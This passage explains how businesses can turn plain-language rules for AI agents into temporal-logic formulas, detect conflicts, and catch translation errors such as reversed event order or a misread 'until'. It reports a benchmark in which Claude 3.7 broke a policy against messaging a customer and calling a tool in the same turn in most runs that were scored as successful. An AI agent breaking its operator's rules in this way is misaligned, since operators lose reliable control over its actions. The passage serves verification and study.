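4. A solver tests whether all the contracts can hold together. If not, it finds the smallest groups of rules that conflict.

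The conflict test would detect that one rule requires a shipment in every conversation while another forbids all shipments, but it would not detect a translation that reverses the order of events, such as G(ship → F paid). This formula lets the shop ship first as long as payment follows, and it creates no contradiction. Translating it back into plain language should reveal the mistake, because the result would be "whenever an order ships, payment is confirmed then or later". But a model that mistranslated the original sentence might repeat the original wording when it translates its formula back, and the reviewer would not see the mistake.

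The word "until" causes a subtler mistake. In one rule from Alamdari and colleagues' tests, after a square appears, no fox should appear until a circle does. Their precise version also requires a circle to appear eventually, which the everyday sentence does not specify. The shipping formula needs its second half for the same reason.

A company that enforces its policy exactly must also decide which sentences it means as rules. In another benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used, all three policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97 to 99 per cent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. The share of tasks that it completed without a violation in all four attempts was zero with that rule included, and rose to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three fields when the researchers left the rule out.

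An author who is unsure of a rule's translation into a temporal formula can ask for two independent translations and compare them with the equivalence check for automata. If they differ, the check returns a conversation that one allows and the other forbids. For the shipping rule with and without its second half, it returns a conversation in which nobody pays and nothing ships. Someone who can't read temporal formulas can still say whether the shop permits that.
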